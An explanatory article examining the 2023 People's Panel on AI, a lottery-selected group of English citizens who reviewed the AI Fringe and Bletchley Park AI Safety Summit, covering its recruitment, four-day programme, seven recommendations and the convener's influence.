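# The People's Panel on AI at the 2023 AI Fringe and Bletchley Summit

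## Why a public panel was set up beside the AI Safety Summit

The People's Panel on AI was a group of 11 people chosen by lottery from across England. They spent four days in London in autumn 2023 listening to debates about artificial intelligence (AI), then made seven recommendations on how to govern it. The campaign group Connected by Data convened the panel to coincide with the AI Safety Summit, an invitation-only meeting that the UK government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The panel has no connection with the Greater Manchester People's Panel for AI, which Manchester Metropolitan University began in 2022. In that project, nine local people questioned businesses and researchers about their AI products.

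### The summit and the Fringe

The summit had a narrow subject. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023) defined "frontier AI" as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and it identified two kinds of risk: misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government wanted the summit to produce a shared understanding of these risks and a process for working on them internationally. It also wanted to decide what individual organisations should do about safety, find areas for joint research and show some good uses of AI. It largely left out bias, misinformation and mass automation, arguing that other international bodies and domestic regulation were already dealing with them.

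Officials planned for around 100 participants at the summit, but about 150 government and industry leaders attended, according to Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing to keep discussing how to deploy AI safely. The public could watch the keynote speeches on a livestream but not the roundtables. The UK government published written notes on the roundtables in *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023).

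The AI Fringe was an open series of events, separate from the summit, that ran from 30 October to 3 November and centred on the British Library in London. The consultancy Milltown Partners ran it. According to Connected by Data (2024), it grew out of a wish to get industry, academics and civil society talking about AI's current effects on society as well as existential harms. *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, the event's own paper, adds the aim of giving a platform to communities historically underrepresented in such discussions.

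Companies and civil society bodies were both partners in the Fringe, which was not a protest against the summit. They included Google DeepMind, Accenture and the law firm Clifford Chance, as well as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society.

The panel attended the Fringe in person but followed the summit only through livestreams, recordings and documents. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), for example, members spent part of 2 November watching a recording of the previous day's closing plenary, where the summit's working groups reported their conclusions. Members could therefore judge what the summit made public, but they had no way of knowing what was argued in the closed sessions.

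### The organisers' case

Connected by Data is a non-profit company that campaigns for communities to have a powerful say over the data and AI that affect them. It was founded in March 2022 with money from the Shuttleworth Foundation, and had a staff of three when it gave evidence to a parliamentary committee that November, a year before the summit. It asked for regulation that would give affected people and communities a right to take part in developing and governing AI systems. It argued, mostly on practical grounds, that nobody can effectively predict or detect the harms a system may do without those people, and that rules made with them can respond to local circumstances and changing norms.

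There is also a moral argument. *Let's give people power over AI*, an essay by the group's founder, Tennison, and its research director, Davies, argues that legitimate authority over the values built into a technology belongs to the people it affects, not to the companies that sell or install it. A four-day panel can test the practical argument that lay people notice things experts miss, but whether they are entitled to decide is a question of political philosophy that no panel can settle.

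Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made a similar argument in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*. They pointed out that when OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus testified to the US Congress in favour of an AI regulator, neither mentioned the public. They proposed a global assembly of randomly chosen citizens, preferably started by the United Nations, with local assemblies running alongside it. Connected by Data tried something far smaller, which it could set up in six weeks without anyone's permission.

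The summit added a specific grievance. Davies wrote in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* that the government's engagement before the summit had involved "few (if any)" direct discussions with members of the public about trust in AI. He also objected that officials seemed to think communication campaigns about the benefits of AI would cure public scepticism. The panel's first conversations had suggested to him that learning about particular technologies might lead people to trust some of them more and others less, whereas a publicity campaign aims only to increase trust.

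The UK government described its record very differently. Its *AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (2023) described an "ambitious and truly inclusive public dialogue". It reported 24 events, most attended by ministers, with hundreds of individuals, businesses and organisations taking part, and many more people joining through online question sessions. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told Tech Monitor that she was determined to "keep the public informed and invested in shaping our direction".

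The evidence mostly supports Davies's first complaint. The government's partners for the dialogue were the Royal Society, the British Academy, the trade body techUK, the Alan Turing Institute, the Founders Forum and the British Standards Institution, and the people at the events came mainly from business, research, charities and the media. At least one of the four official pre-summit events, the British Academy's, was a private roundtable (British Academy, 2023). The online sessions were a Q&A on X with Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, and another on LinkedIn with Donelan. City AM's *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan should be citizen engagement* concluded, after a contributor had asked the AI minister directly, that these two sessions were the only parts open to the public. The minister had also pointed to earlier consultations on the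 national AI strategy and the AI regulation white paper, each with a little over 400 responses. Anyone who hears of a consultation can answer it, but those who do usually have a prior interest in the subject.

Davies's second complaint is weaker. The government's summary does include the view that more communication about benefits and "positive use cases" would help with the scepticism and fears that are hindering adoption. But officials were reporting what participants had told them, and they warned that a view in the summary might come from a single person and was not government policy. Davies picked the line that best suited his case. According to the same summary, participants also called citizen engagement central to gathering representative information and stressed the importance of hearing public views.

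Weinberg (2026) writes in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that the UK government used AI tools to process input from over 100,000 members of the public before the summit, and that the results informed the Bletchley Declaration. This is hard to reconcile with the government's own summary, which describes no such consultation, even though the government would have had good reason to publicize one.

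### The quarrel over the guest list

On 30 October, the day before the panel arrived in London, Connected by Data published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, criticising the summit. It had coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, and more than 100 organisations and experts signed it. Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported for Connected by Data, in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, that the signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They thought it was preoccupied with remote dangers from systems built by the companies trying to shape the rules, while people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms. The human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 separately called the guest list "far from inclusive".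 Scientific American reported that 11 organisations at the summit had also written a letter objecting to its focus on future risks.

In UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023), Clifford said the meeting was kept small because the venue was small and the discussion had to stay tightly focused. He said the company places were going to firms building the most powerful models so that those firms would face proper scrutiny, and denied that he was shutting others out. Sunak defended the summit's subject matter in a speech quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*. He argued that people need not lose sleep over existential risk now, but that the consequences would be so serious that governments should start by agreeing on what the risks are.

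The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists 46 academic and civil society bodies and 40 companies and industry groups. This is some evidence against the charge that big tech dominated the summit, though it doesn't show who set the agenda. But most of the 46 are universities, think tanks and research institutes. The list does not include the TUC, any other union, or Connected by Data. Two of the panel's backers, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, were invited.

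The two positions concern different questions. A negotiation between governments may well need to be small, but that does not justify talking so little to the public outside it. Connected by Data could do something about this limited contact with the public on a modest budget.

### What a deliberative review is

The method begins with sortition, or choosing people by lottery. Organisers usually stratify the draw, setting targets for traits such as age, sex and region so that the group resembles the population on them. This matters a good deal with small groups. If you drew 12 people at random from a population split evenly between men and women, you would get six of each less than a quarter of the time. Stratifying prevents such imbalances, but only for the traits on the list, and a group of 12 is still too small to serve as an opinion poll. Even if the sample were purely random, the usual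 margin of error on a 50 per cent result would be about 28 points either way.

A mini-public is a group chosen like this that learns about an issue, discusses it and then reports a considered view. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to Athenian democracy and dates its revival to the 2010s, with Irish mini-publics on same-sex marriage and abortion among the best-known cases. Unlike a survey, which records what a large number of people already think, often about something they have had no reason to consider, a mini-public gives a few people time and evidence to learn about an issue before asking what they think.

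Most famous mini-publics are assemblies, in which a parliament or government gives members a question, such as whether to change the law on abortion, and they work towards an answer that the sponsor has at least undertaken to consider. In a deliberative review, members publicly assess something that already exists, such as a conference or a proposed law. Connected by Data says the task is to "observe, interrogate and publicly review" debates and decisions about AI. Davies (2023) told observers beforehand, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*, that the panel's members would explore how far the ideas on offer at the summit and the Fringe fitted the opportunities and risks that concerned them most.

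A review gives the public less power than an assembly does. Connected by Data accepted that the approach might not make the public decision makers, but argued that it would still give them a voice that policymakers would hear while people were paying attention. The drawback is that policymakers and others don't have to respond to a review that they didn't request.

The organisers drew on the Citizens' Initiative Review in Oregon, where voters decide many laws directly by ballot. A panel of randomly selected voters spends several days on one ballot measure. The panellists question campaigners on both sides and independent experts, and write a statement of the most reliable information and the best arguments they found. The state prints the statement in the pamphlet that goes to every registered voter before the election. The *Evaluation of the 2010 Citizens' Initiative Review* (2021) covers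 the first two panels, which met in 2010. Oregon formally adopted the process in 2011.

The panels did not have to agree. On Measure 74, a proposal for medical marijuana dispensaries, 13 of the 24 panellists were in favour. The panel's statement, included in a collection from the Citizens' Initiative Review (2021), gives that number above their reasons, so voters could see how close the panel had been. There is some evidence that the statements help voters. In LSE USAPP's *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens' Initiative Reviews can improve voters' decision-making* (2017), the researcher John Gastil reported benefits for voters who read one on a criminal justice measure. According to Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2026), Oregon has held only a handful of reviews, because bringing two dozen people together for a week or so is expensive and funding has been inconsistent.

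The People's Panel followed the Oregon model but lacked some of the conditions that make it work there. An Oregon panel considers a single text, with organised advocates for and against it, and reports to people who are about to vote. The People's Panel attended a week of talks on subjects from social media to catastrophic risk. Its report went to officials, companies and campaigners, who had no vote to cast and could ignore it.

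### Who paid for it and who ran it

Several organisations shared the work. Hopkins Van Mil's *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* gives the facilitators' account of the arrangement. The Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public (KCESP) says that Connected by Data and Hopkins Van Mil approached it for help.

| Organisation | Role |
|---|---|
| Connected by Data | Convened and organised the panel |
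| Sortition Foundation | Selected the members by stratified lottery |
| Hopkins Van Mil | Facilitated the deliberation and reported its findings |
| Mozilla Foundation | "Anchor funder" |
| Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery | Funder; partner in the Hopes and Fears Lab |
| Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public | Funder; ran the Hopes and Fears Lab, where members talked with AI scientists; sat on the advisory group |
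| ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI initiative | Partner in the Hopes and Fears Lab |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Funded the independent evaluation; sat on the advisory group |
| Milltown Partners | Ran the AI Fringe; sat on the advisory group |

The open letter matters when judging the panel's verdict on the summit. In it, the body that convened the panel had told the prime minister that same week that his summit was a missed opportunity, and Mozilla, the main funder, had also signed. Outside specialists ran the lottery and the facilitation, which was a sensible protection because it kept the campaigners from picking the members or running their discussions. The evaluation was a weaker protection because the Ada Lovelace Institute, which paid for it, had also advised on the project.

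## How the panel was recruited and what it did in four days

### Recruitment

The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs lotteries for citizens' assemblies, recruited the members from an opt-in list. Davies told observers that more than 490 people on the list had expressed an interest. The foundation drew 12 of them by stratified lottery.

According to Tennison and Davies, the draw took account of people's age, gender, ethnicity, region and familiarity with AI, as well as whether their area was rural or urban and how deprived it was. Members were aged 22 to 70. At least one had been an engineer, and others were carers, worked in the civil service or ran a tearoom.

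A lottery for 12 seats can match the population on each of seven traits separately but not on all of them together, because even two categories per trait would give 128 possible combinations. For example, a panel could have the right number of young people and the right number of rural people without including anyone who was both.

Familiarity with AI was probably the most useful of the selection criteria. Panels, like consultations, attract people who already follow the subject, so the foundation chose some members who felt confident explaining how AI works and others who had never thought about it. But no quota could correct for willingness to take part, because every member had joined a list, answered a message and kept four weekdays free.

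The Sortition Foundation doesn't usually start from such a list. Its *Why Sortition Algorithms?* gives the standard first step as sending letters to thousands of randomly chosen households. Belgium did this for a panel on AI in early 2024, when it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. The organisers posted personal invitations to 16,200 addresses picked at random from a database of three million, using the post to reach people who were not online. They sent half the letters to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, who are less likely to volunteer. Missions Publiques (2024), one of the three firms that ran the panel, reported 1,170 replies, or 7.22 per cent. (FPS Foreign Affairs, the Belgian foreign ministry, gives 1,070, but the percentage fits the higher figure.) A stratified selection from those who replied then produced a panel of 60.

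Inviting people by random letter does not remove self-selection. More than nine in ten Belgians who got a letter did not reply, and people who had not gone beyond lower secondary school took 10 of the 60 seats, or 17 per cent, against the organisers' target of 22 per cent. But nearly anyone in the Belgian database could have received a letter, whereas people in England who were not on the opt-in list had no chance of joining the People's Panel. The Belgian organisers also did more to make it easier to take part. They held the meetings at weekends, paid each member 320 euros, arranged childcare, and offered hotel rooms to those who lived more than 100 kilometres from Brussels.

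Using the list saved Connected by Data time, because it did not have to post thousands of letters and wait for replies. Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024), an account of a talk by Davies, explains that the panel had a higher target for retired people because they were free to attend in person at short notice. This bias is awkward for a panel on AI, because mid-career people, who were harder to recruit, have more to lose if AI changes their jobs. Open Future also mentions a higher target for ethnic minorities, while Davies described the panel's ethnic mix as broadly matching the UK population, though in a group of 12 the difference between those descriptions might be one person.

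All 12 members joined the first online meeting, but by the end of the week there were 11. In *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023), Davies thanked 11 people by name without explaining who had dropped out or why. He also described them as "drawn from across England", although KCESP described the twelve as coming from across the UK. Davies's version is more reliable because he was one of the organisers and published a map of where members had travelled from. The panel therefore had nobody from Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, although it made recommendations for the whole UK.

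### The programme

The members met on Zoom on Wednesday 25 October for a two-hour introduction. Some had used AI at work or planned a holiday with ChatGPT, and others had never used an AI tool. When the organisers asked which issues were already on their minds, they talked about jobs, social media algorithms, manipulated information and the danger of relying on AI. Many of their positive examples of AI came from healthcare.

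Tennison and Davies list four tasks that the organisers set the panel:

1. Summarise what members had learned.
2. Assess it against their own hopes and expectations.
3. Envision how people might take part in decisions about AI in the future.
4. Recommend what should happen next.

The members' third task was to work out how the public should be involved, a leading question because it assumes that the public should be involved.

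The members travelled to London on the morning of Tuesday 31 October, leaving half a day for the programme. They began with AI already in everyday use, such as smart speakers, facial recognition and social media feeds. Davies thought working out the right rules for familiar tools could guide the regulation of frontier ones. Members asked, for example, whether smart speakers should have different default settings for controlling and using recordings.

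They then went to the British Library to hear Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister and by then a senior executive at Meta, and Madhumita Murgia of the Financial Times. A discussion of AI safety with the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt and the MP Chloe Smith followed. The panel spent the last hour of the day reflecting on what it had heard, with help from Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation, who studies bias in the data used to train AI. By the evening, members were worried that this data would perpetuate inequality and that developers spent too little time making it fair. They had also learned about model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models get worse. It is hard to tell how far the members' concerns were their own and how far they came from the speakers. One member had not expected "to have so much to say already".

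In the first session on Wednesday, members used ChatGPT themselves. When someone asked who the prime minister was, it replied that as of January 2022 it was Boris Johnson, who had left office more than a year before the session. A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date and has no information about later events unless developers retrain it or connect it to a live source. Davies (2023) reported in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* that this was one of the big surprises for many members.

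The same day, they visited the Hopes and Fears Lab, where members of the public talk with scientists in a set made of painted cardboard. According to the Kavli Foundation's *The Hopes and Fears Lab*, each scientist sits at a table with a pad of paper and a 15-minute hourglass, without slides or a prepared talk. Beforehand, the organisers ask the scientists how they would explain their work to a nine-year-old or an 80-year-old parent, and encourage them to talk about what they feel as well as what they know. Catherine Galloway, who devised the Lab, took the idea partly from the Human Library, a project founded in Denmark in which visitors "check out" a person instead of a book. She dislikes conference panels because about four people get to ask a question and everyone else goes home frustrated.

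KCESP ran a separate session of the Lab for the panel, with conversations about AI and truth and about AI in health, work and creative jobs. Several members called it a highlight of the week. Unlike the Fringe's stage events, it let them keep asking a scientist questions until they understood the answer.

Later on Wednesday the panel attended a Fringe session on public voice and AI. Members asked the speakers, "Aren't we approaching this the wrong way around?" They thought the discussion should start with what is good for society before turning to technology. In the evening they split into groups and wrote questions of this kind, including how people want to work and travel, how to improve education and whether we need schools at all. Some members also doubted that faster scriptwriting or film-making would be worth losing jobs and room for creativity.

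On Thursday members went to a Fringe session on the future of work and then to the offices of Digital Catapult, an innovation agency, where they watched the recording of the summit's closing plenary and discussed it. Back at the British Library, they had a session of their own with four experts on what government, industry, academia and civil society should each do about AI. Connected by Data names the experts:

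- Katie Arthur, from the government's technology department
- Martin Tisné, of Luminate, a philanthropic organisation
- Jack Stilgoe, of the research programme Responsible AI UK
- Abigail Gilbert, of the Institute for the Future of Work

None of them worked for an AI company, although industry's role was one of the subjects. Members heard company speakers at other times that week, including Clegg and, later on Thursday, Andy Parsons of Adobe in a session on protecting democracy. They finished the day by imagining a 2028 in which AI had gone well.

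The week's speakers also leaned towards public participation, and nobody had the job of arguing against it. Stilgoe had praised the panel from the stage on Wednesday. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, who spoke in the session on democracy, had highlighted calls for randomly chosen citizens on AI advisory bodies while at the summit the day before. But one panel member, Janet, later recalled at a Connected by Data event that someone had told the panel ordinary citizens can't understand the technology.

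The Belgian organisers took more care than those in London to avoid steering the discussion. They put off any formal presentation of AI because they thought it would set the terms. Members first said what they thought and felt about AI and tried 15 applications of it, and experts then answered the members' questions. In London, the everyday examples on Tuesday and the expert session on Thursday served a similar purpose, but for much of the week members had to work with the speakers and subjects the Fringe had scheduled.

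They spent Friday morning reviewing the summit and the Fringe and drafting recommendations. At 13:30 they presented the results for about 15 minutes at Friends House, a Quaker building near Euston station, to an audience in the room and online. People from techUK, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Google responded. Davies then asked everyone present whether they would commit to championing a message or recommendation. The facilitators typed up the flip charts and transcribed the sessions afterwards, and a fuller summary of the findings came out two weeks later (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*).

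### How members' views changed

Tennison and Davies wrote that fear was members' main emotion about AI at the start, and that they grew more hopeful as they learned what the tools could not do. When members found that ChatGPT had a cut-off date and couldn't tell them about that day's weather, it became "less magical, and more of a tool they could wield". One of the facilitators had drawn the same conclusion on the Wednesday.

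Members' feelings about AI were more mixed at the start than this account suggests. At the Zoom meeting, the organisers asked them for one word to sum up how they felt. The answers included "frightened", "nervous" and "trepidation", but also "curious", "intrigued" and "potential".

Members' views still differed at the end. A facilitator quoted in the AI Fringe paper wrote that "a number of participants" left with fewer fears, a more positive attitude and more confidence that they could challenge uses of AI that worked against them. One member had moved "from the middle, to be more hopeful", but wanted to know who would pay for the education people would need. Another was "still on the fence" on Wednesday evening, though with different hopes and concerns from before. Members also had new worries, such as AI's effect on the climate and what private companies might do with tools that would be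 useful in public hands.

Learning about AI's limits made some members less afraid of it, but also less hopeful about its use in medicine, the field where members had been most optimistic. After talking to the scientists, one concluded that AI mainly seemed to save time, and another that it could not do better than a doctor where there was no data to learn from.

All of this comes from people who organised or facilitated the panel and chose which members to quote. They had good reason to want the story to be true, since it supports their argument that the public can learn about AI quickly and discuss it sensibly. Davies and the Fringe paper quote individual members but give no count of how many changed their minds.

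The Belgian organisers did measure the change, by giving their panel the same questionnaire at the beginning and the end, with answers on a scale from 1 to 5. According to Missions Publiques, average agreement with "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and agreement that its development was worrying fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatened employment fell furthest, from 2.9 to 1.5. This makes the London account more believable, because a larger group that went through a similar process moved in the same direction. But neither project had a comparison group, and learning about AI's limits is only one possible explanation. Members of both panels also spent days with people who work on AI, many of whom presumably like it, and that contact may have affected their views as much as the information did.

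Another problem is that the limit that struck the London members most was specific to the tools of 2023. Today's assistants routinely search the web and could easily name the prime minister. The members' more general lesson still holds, because the underlying models still have cut-off dates. But if members became more hopeful about AI because they watched it get an easy question wrong, a panel using current tools might not, since it would see fewer such mistakes. Anyone repeating the exercise should rethink the hands-on session and not expect the same reaction.

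### Six weeks from design to delivery

The organisers designed and delivered the panel in six weeks. Hopkins Van Mil announced it on 11 October, less than three weeks before members were due in London. Connected by Data argued that the project showed public deliberation could be agile, with "no necessary mismatch" between its speed and the pace of technical development. By Thursday, after "six or so hours" of discussing AI, members were giving informed opinions on how to govern it.

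The panel also relied on work done outside the six weeks. Open Future points out that the project depended on the Sortition Foundation's existing methods and tools and on the AI Fringe's budget and set-up. Other people had already found a venue and booked dozens of speakers. Without a conference to attach itself to, a group would need more time or much more money to do the same thing.

Henrietta Hopkins, the director of Hopkins Van Mil and the panel's lead facilitator, had worried that such a fast process would not allow proper deliberation, but she changed her mind during the project. At the later Connected by Data event, she said that the speed had created momentum and that the intensity of the week had helped members trust one another enough to share their views without having to agree. She also said that she had kept strictly to the principles of deliberation and was now trying to bring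 "lightning deliberation" into her other work.

Her opinion carries some weight because she had run slower processes and had expected this one to suffer by comparison. But she was also judging her own firm's work, and she mainly described how well the group got on. Members can trust one another and still not have had enough time to test an idea. Janet called the week exhausting and said that members were waking at 3 a.m. to write down questions for the next day, but she also said that a number of them described the experience as life-changing.

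The panel had the least time for its main task, which was to judge what the summit had produced. The governments at the summit published the Bletchley Declaration on Wednesday, members watched the closing plenary on Thursday, and they had to present their verdict at lunchtime on Friday. That left them less than two days, during which they also had other sessions to attend. The Belgian panel had about a month between one weekend and the next, so members could read, talk to their families and reconsider their views. On a third weekend, experts criticised its draft before members voted on each message. The People's Panel had one morning to draft its recommendations, and nobody from outside checked whether they were workable before the public heard them.

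Recruitment suffered from the short preparation time, and adding days to the panel would not have fixed that. If Connected by Data had known about the Fringe in time, or had been able to plan for the next summit instead, it could have started recruiting earlier, with letters to random addresses, and still kept the four intense days that Hopkins valued.

The independent evaluator, whose report the Ada Lovelace Institute funded, followed the panel through the week and surveyed observers. Davies told observers on Wednesday that the evaluator was also there partly to "help us adjust as we go". This was sensible, but it meant that the evaluator was assessing a process he or she had helped to shape.

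## What the panel recommended and how it judged the summit

The panel presented seven recommendations on Friday 3 November, and Davies published them in that day's bulletin. Most are a sentence or two long, and few specify who should act. The AI Fringe paper's chapter on the panel, which Connected by Data edited, assigns most of the work to governments. The table below puts the recommendations in plainer words. The second column is partly inference.

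| Recommendation | Who would have to act | What the panel offered | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Create a worldwide body to govern AI | Governments acting together | Seats for citizens and impartial experts, and cooperation between regulators that includes poorer countries | Its legal powers, and how to choose the citizens |
| 2. Put citizens at the centre of governing AI in the UK | UK government | Expert roundtables that supply evidence | Which decisions, and who has the last word |
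| 3. Teach people about AI at school, at home, at work and in the community | Governments, schools, employers | Teaching on risks, such as addiction to social media, as well as opportunities | Who would write it and pay for it |
| 4. Help workers adapt, leaving nobody behind | Government and employers | A training fund that employers pay into | Which employers pay, how much, and who qualifies |
| 5. Continue the national conversation | UK government or another sponsor | Keeping the People's Panel | Its budget, and how long members would serve |
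| 6. Work together on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs | Everyone with a stake in AI | Nothing specific | Who would start, and what the vision would be for |
| 7. Be transparent at all times | AI developers and other organisations involved | A "black box flight recorder" for AI models | What to record, and who could open it |

The first recommendation goes further than anything governments agreed at Bletchley. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), they resolved to cooperate through "existing international fora" and future summits but created no governing body.

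The organisers later changed the second recommendation slightly. In the panel's version, roundtables of scientists, ethicists, campaigners, academics and companies give evidence, and then government and citizens "work with roundtables on decisions". In Tennison and Davies's restatement, the roundtables only inform the decisions, which government and citizens make together. The change removes companies and experts from the final stage and gives citizens a larger share of the power, which is what Connected by Data campaigns for.

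The third recommendation is in tension with Davies's complaint that officials wanted to overcome public scepticism with communication campaigns. The panel's version would at least cover the risks, but a government could easily claim to have met the recommendation with the kind of campaign he disliked.

Keeping the same panel, as in the fifth recommendation, would also weaken the reason for choosing people by lottery. Members who followed AI for several years would know more but have less and less in common with the public. Replacing some of them by lottery each year would solve this.

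### The training fund and the flight recorder

The panel suggested an employer-funded "tax pot" for training and reskilling. It did not say whether all employers should pay or only those replacing staff with AI. Charging all employers would be simple, and the UK already collected a similar apprenticeship levy on large employers' pay bills, but a care home that had automated nothing would help pay to retrain people laid off by a bank. Charging only firms that cut jobs because of AI would put the cost on those who gain, but someone would have to show that AI was the reason for the cuts, and a firm could avoid the charge by not replacing people who left.

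Connected by Data quoted someone at Friday's presentation who liked this recommendation because it was "specific and tangible with training and taxes". Tennison and Davies left out the fund when they restated the list, so readers can't tell from their version that the panel wanted employers to pay.

The flight recorder is an analogy with aircraft, whose recorders store instrument readings and cockpit sound throughout a flight for investigators to recover after a crash. The AI Fringe paper describes the AI version as a tamper-proof audit trail of "private activity" that investigators and inquiries could open when that was in the public interest. The record would stay closed while the system was working normally, which would protect intellectual property from competitors.

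The panel did not say what the recorder would record, and "private activity" could mean two things. The recorder could log how a system is used: what information went in, what came out, which version of the model was running and whether a person overruled it. That would help to explain why a bank's software refused someone a loan. The recorder could instead log what the developer did, including the training data it chose, its safety tests and its reasons for releasing the model, which would help to show whether the company knew about a fault.

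The recommendation and the Fringe paper also differ on who could open the record. Under the recommendation, it "can be shared openly when things go wrong", whereas the Fringe paper mentions only investigators and inquiries. The Fringe paper's version protects companies much better, because an investigator can read a trade secret without publishing it. It is also closer to aviation, where investigators publish their findings but generally keep cockpit audio confidential.

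A bigger problem is knowing when to open it. A plane crash is obvious, but someone rejected for a job by a biased system may never find out that anything went wrong. To catch such cases, a regulator would have to inspect records routinely.

A closed record also fits poorly with transparency "at all times". Members seem to have differed on how much secrecy to accept. One wanted "full disclosure" about social media algorithms, and another wanted a balance between making money and being honest with the public.

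### Red lines, penalties and life in 2028

Members also discussed red lines that AI should not cross. According to Davies, they did not want AI to:

- make society more unequal or divided
- profile people in ways that undermine equality
- abuse personal data
- replace human contact where that is best for society, or replace people in critical roles such as judge and juror

The rule about judges and jurors would be the easiest to write into law, since anyone could see whether a court had broken it. The rule about inequality would be the hardest, because many useful inventions have made some people richer than others, and it would rarely be possible to blame a single product for a more unequal society. The Fringe paper says that social media platforms already "frequently risk crossing" the red lines.

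Members wanted binding law with consequences for those who broke it. The European Union was then finishing its AI Act, and they asked why the UK was not doing something similar. "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" one asked. This was the panel's firmest demand of government, but none of the seven recommendations mentions binding law or penalties, perhaps because members had only a morning to write them. A minister who read only the list could accept nearly all of it and still rely on voluntary codes.

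On Thursday, members wrote the "postcard from the future", which describes 2028 if AI has gone well. Connected by Data printed it in full. In the postcard, pupils have individually designed lessons, and people with limited mobility have regained some independence. AI helps with cancer research and automates prescriptions. Farmers use it to plan crop rotations that raise yields and reduce world hunger. AI also detects harmful content online, backed by legislation with "serious consequences if broken". People work "smarter, not harder" and spend less time looking at screens, and society has not forgotten those who lost their jobs.

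Some of this was very ambitious for five years, and some has little to do with technology. In the postcard, for example, AI makes housing affordable by analysing land use and supporting "better inheritance policies", but a government could change inheritance policy without AI. The postcard is more useful as a statement of priorities. Nearly every item starts from a need that people had before AI, and members had told the Fringe's speakers that the discussion should start there. The postcard also supplies some of the content missing from the sixth recommendation. On the same day, the summit held its own roundtable on international priorities for AI up to 2028. The UK government says the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, chaired it.

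### What members thought of the week

On Friday morning the panel listed what it had been glad to hear during the week and what it had wanted to hear more about. The lists cover the Fringe and the summit together, so it is not always clear which event a comment refers to.

Members were glad that speakers had discussed the creative industries, education, jobs and elections and stressed regulation, and glad to hear that not everyone thinks AI is a good idea. They welcomed the Bletchley Declaration's recognition that safety matters, along with comparisons to safety in nuclear power and aviation. The Declaration makes no such comparisons, so members probably heard them from speakers. Computer Weekly reported that at the summit Ian Hogarth, chair of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, had compared AI to the nuclear industry and to medicines.

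The panel members wanted to hear more about climate, the power of technologists, current harms, the role of citizens, and practical ways to stay safe from AI "as a possible weapon of mass destruction". Readers can check how fair these complaints were against the summit's published documents.

The Declaration mentions climate and clean energy only as areas where AI could help, and does not mention the energy that AI uses. The panel's complaint about this seems fair, since members had also found the Fringe's examples of AI for climate action very limited.

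The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, warned at the end of the summit's first day against repeating the concentration of power that came with the internet. But this was a brief remark in a report on scientific research, and the Bletchley Declaration does not mention concentration of power.

The Declaration calls fairness, privacy and bias "critically important" but leaves them largely to existing international efforts. One roundtable went much further, describing the risks that frontier AI already posed to society as an existential threat to democracy and human rights. But neither the Declaration nor the UK government's notes on the first day's roundtables mention social media, which especially worried panel members.

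**Citizens.** The same roundtable said governments should seek out a wide cross-section of citizens, for example to sit on advisory boards. The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, told reporters she would like more "ordinary people" at future summits. But the Declaration's list of who has a role in making AI safe includes nations, international bodies, companies, civil society and academia, and leaves out the public.

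The most surprising item concerns weapons of mass destruction, because the convener's own open letter had called the summit "overly focused" on remote risks, as Cantwell-Corn reported. The panel cared about present harms but also wanted more practical work on catastrophic ones. Davies listed whether AI could "get into the wrong hands" among the questions members asked at their first Zoom meeting, before the Fringe began, so the concern did not come only from the week's speakers.

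The panel members were right that the summit was better at describing this danger than at preventing it. The summit discussed the danger at length, and one roundtable concluded that the best models of the day made it slightly easier for unskilled attackers to design biological or chemical weapons, and that work on adequate safeguards was at an early stage. The summit's main practical step came on the second day, when, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies and discussed how governments and developers should work together. They said in a statement that models should be tested for dangerous capabilities before and after companies deploy them, and that governments planned to invest in this testing, "depending on their circumstances" (UK government). Panel members had less than a day to consider this statement, if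 they saw it at all.

The panel's interest in extreme risks was still narrower than the summit's. It asked about AI as a weapon, which is a form of misuse, but its review does not mention loss of control, the summit's other main subject. None of the seven recommendations deals specifically with catastrophic risk, although a global governing body could.

### How far the convener's cause shaped the results

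In three of its seven recommendations, the panel explicitly asked for citizens to help govern AI, and its recommendation on inclusive collaboration suggested something similar. Connected by Data exists to advance that cause. Its *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) promoted a briefing that drew on the panel and called on conference organisers, sponsors and decision-makers to hold and fund more deliberative reviews.

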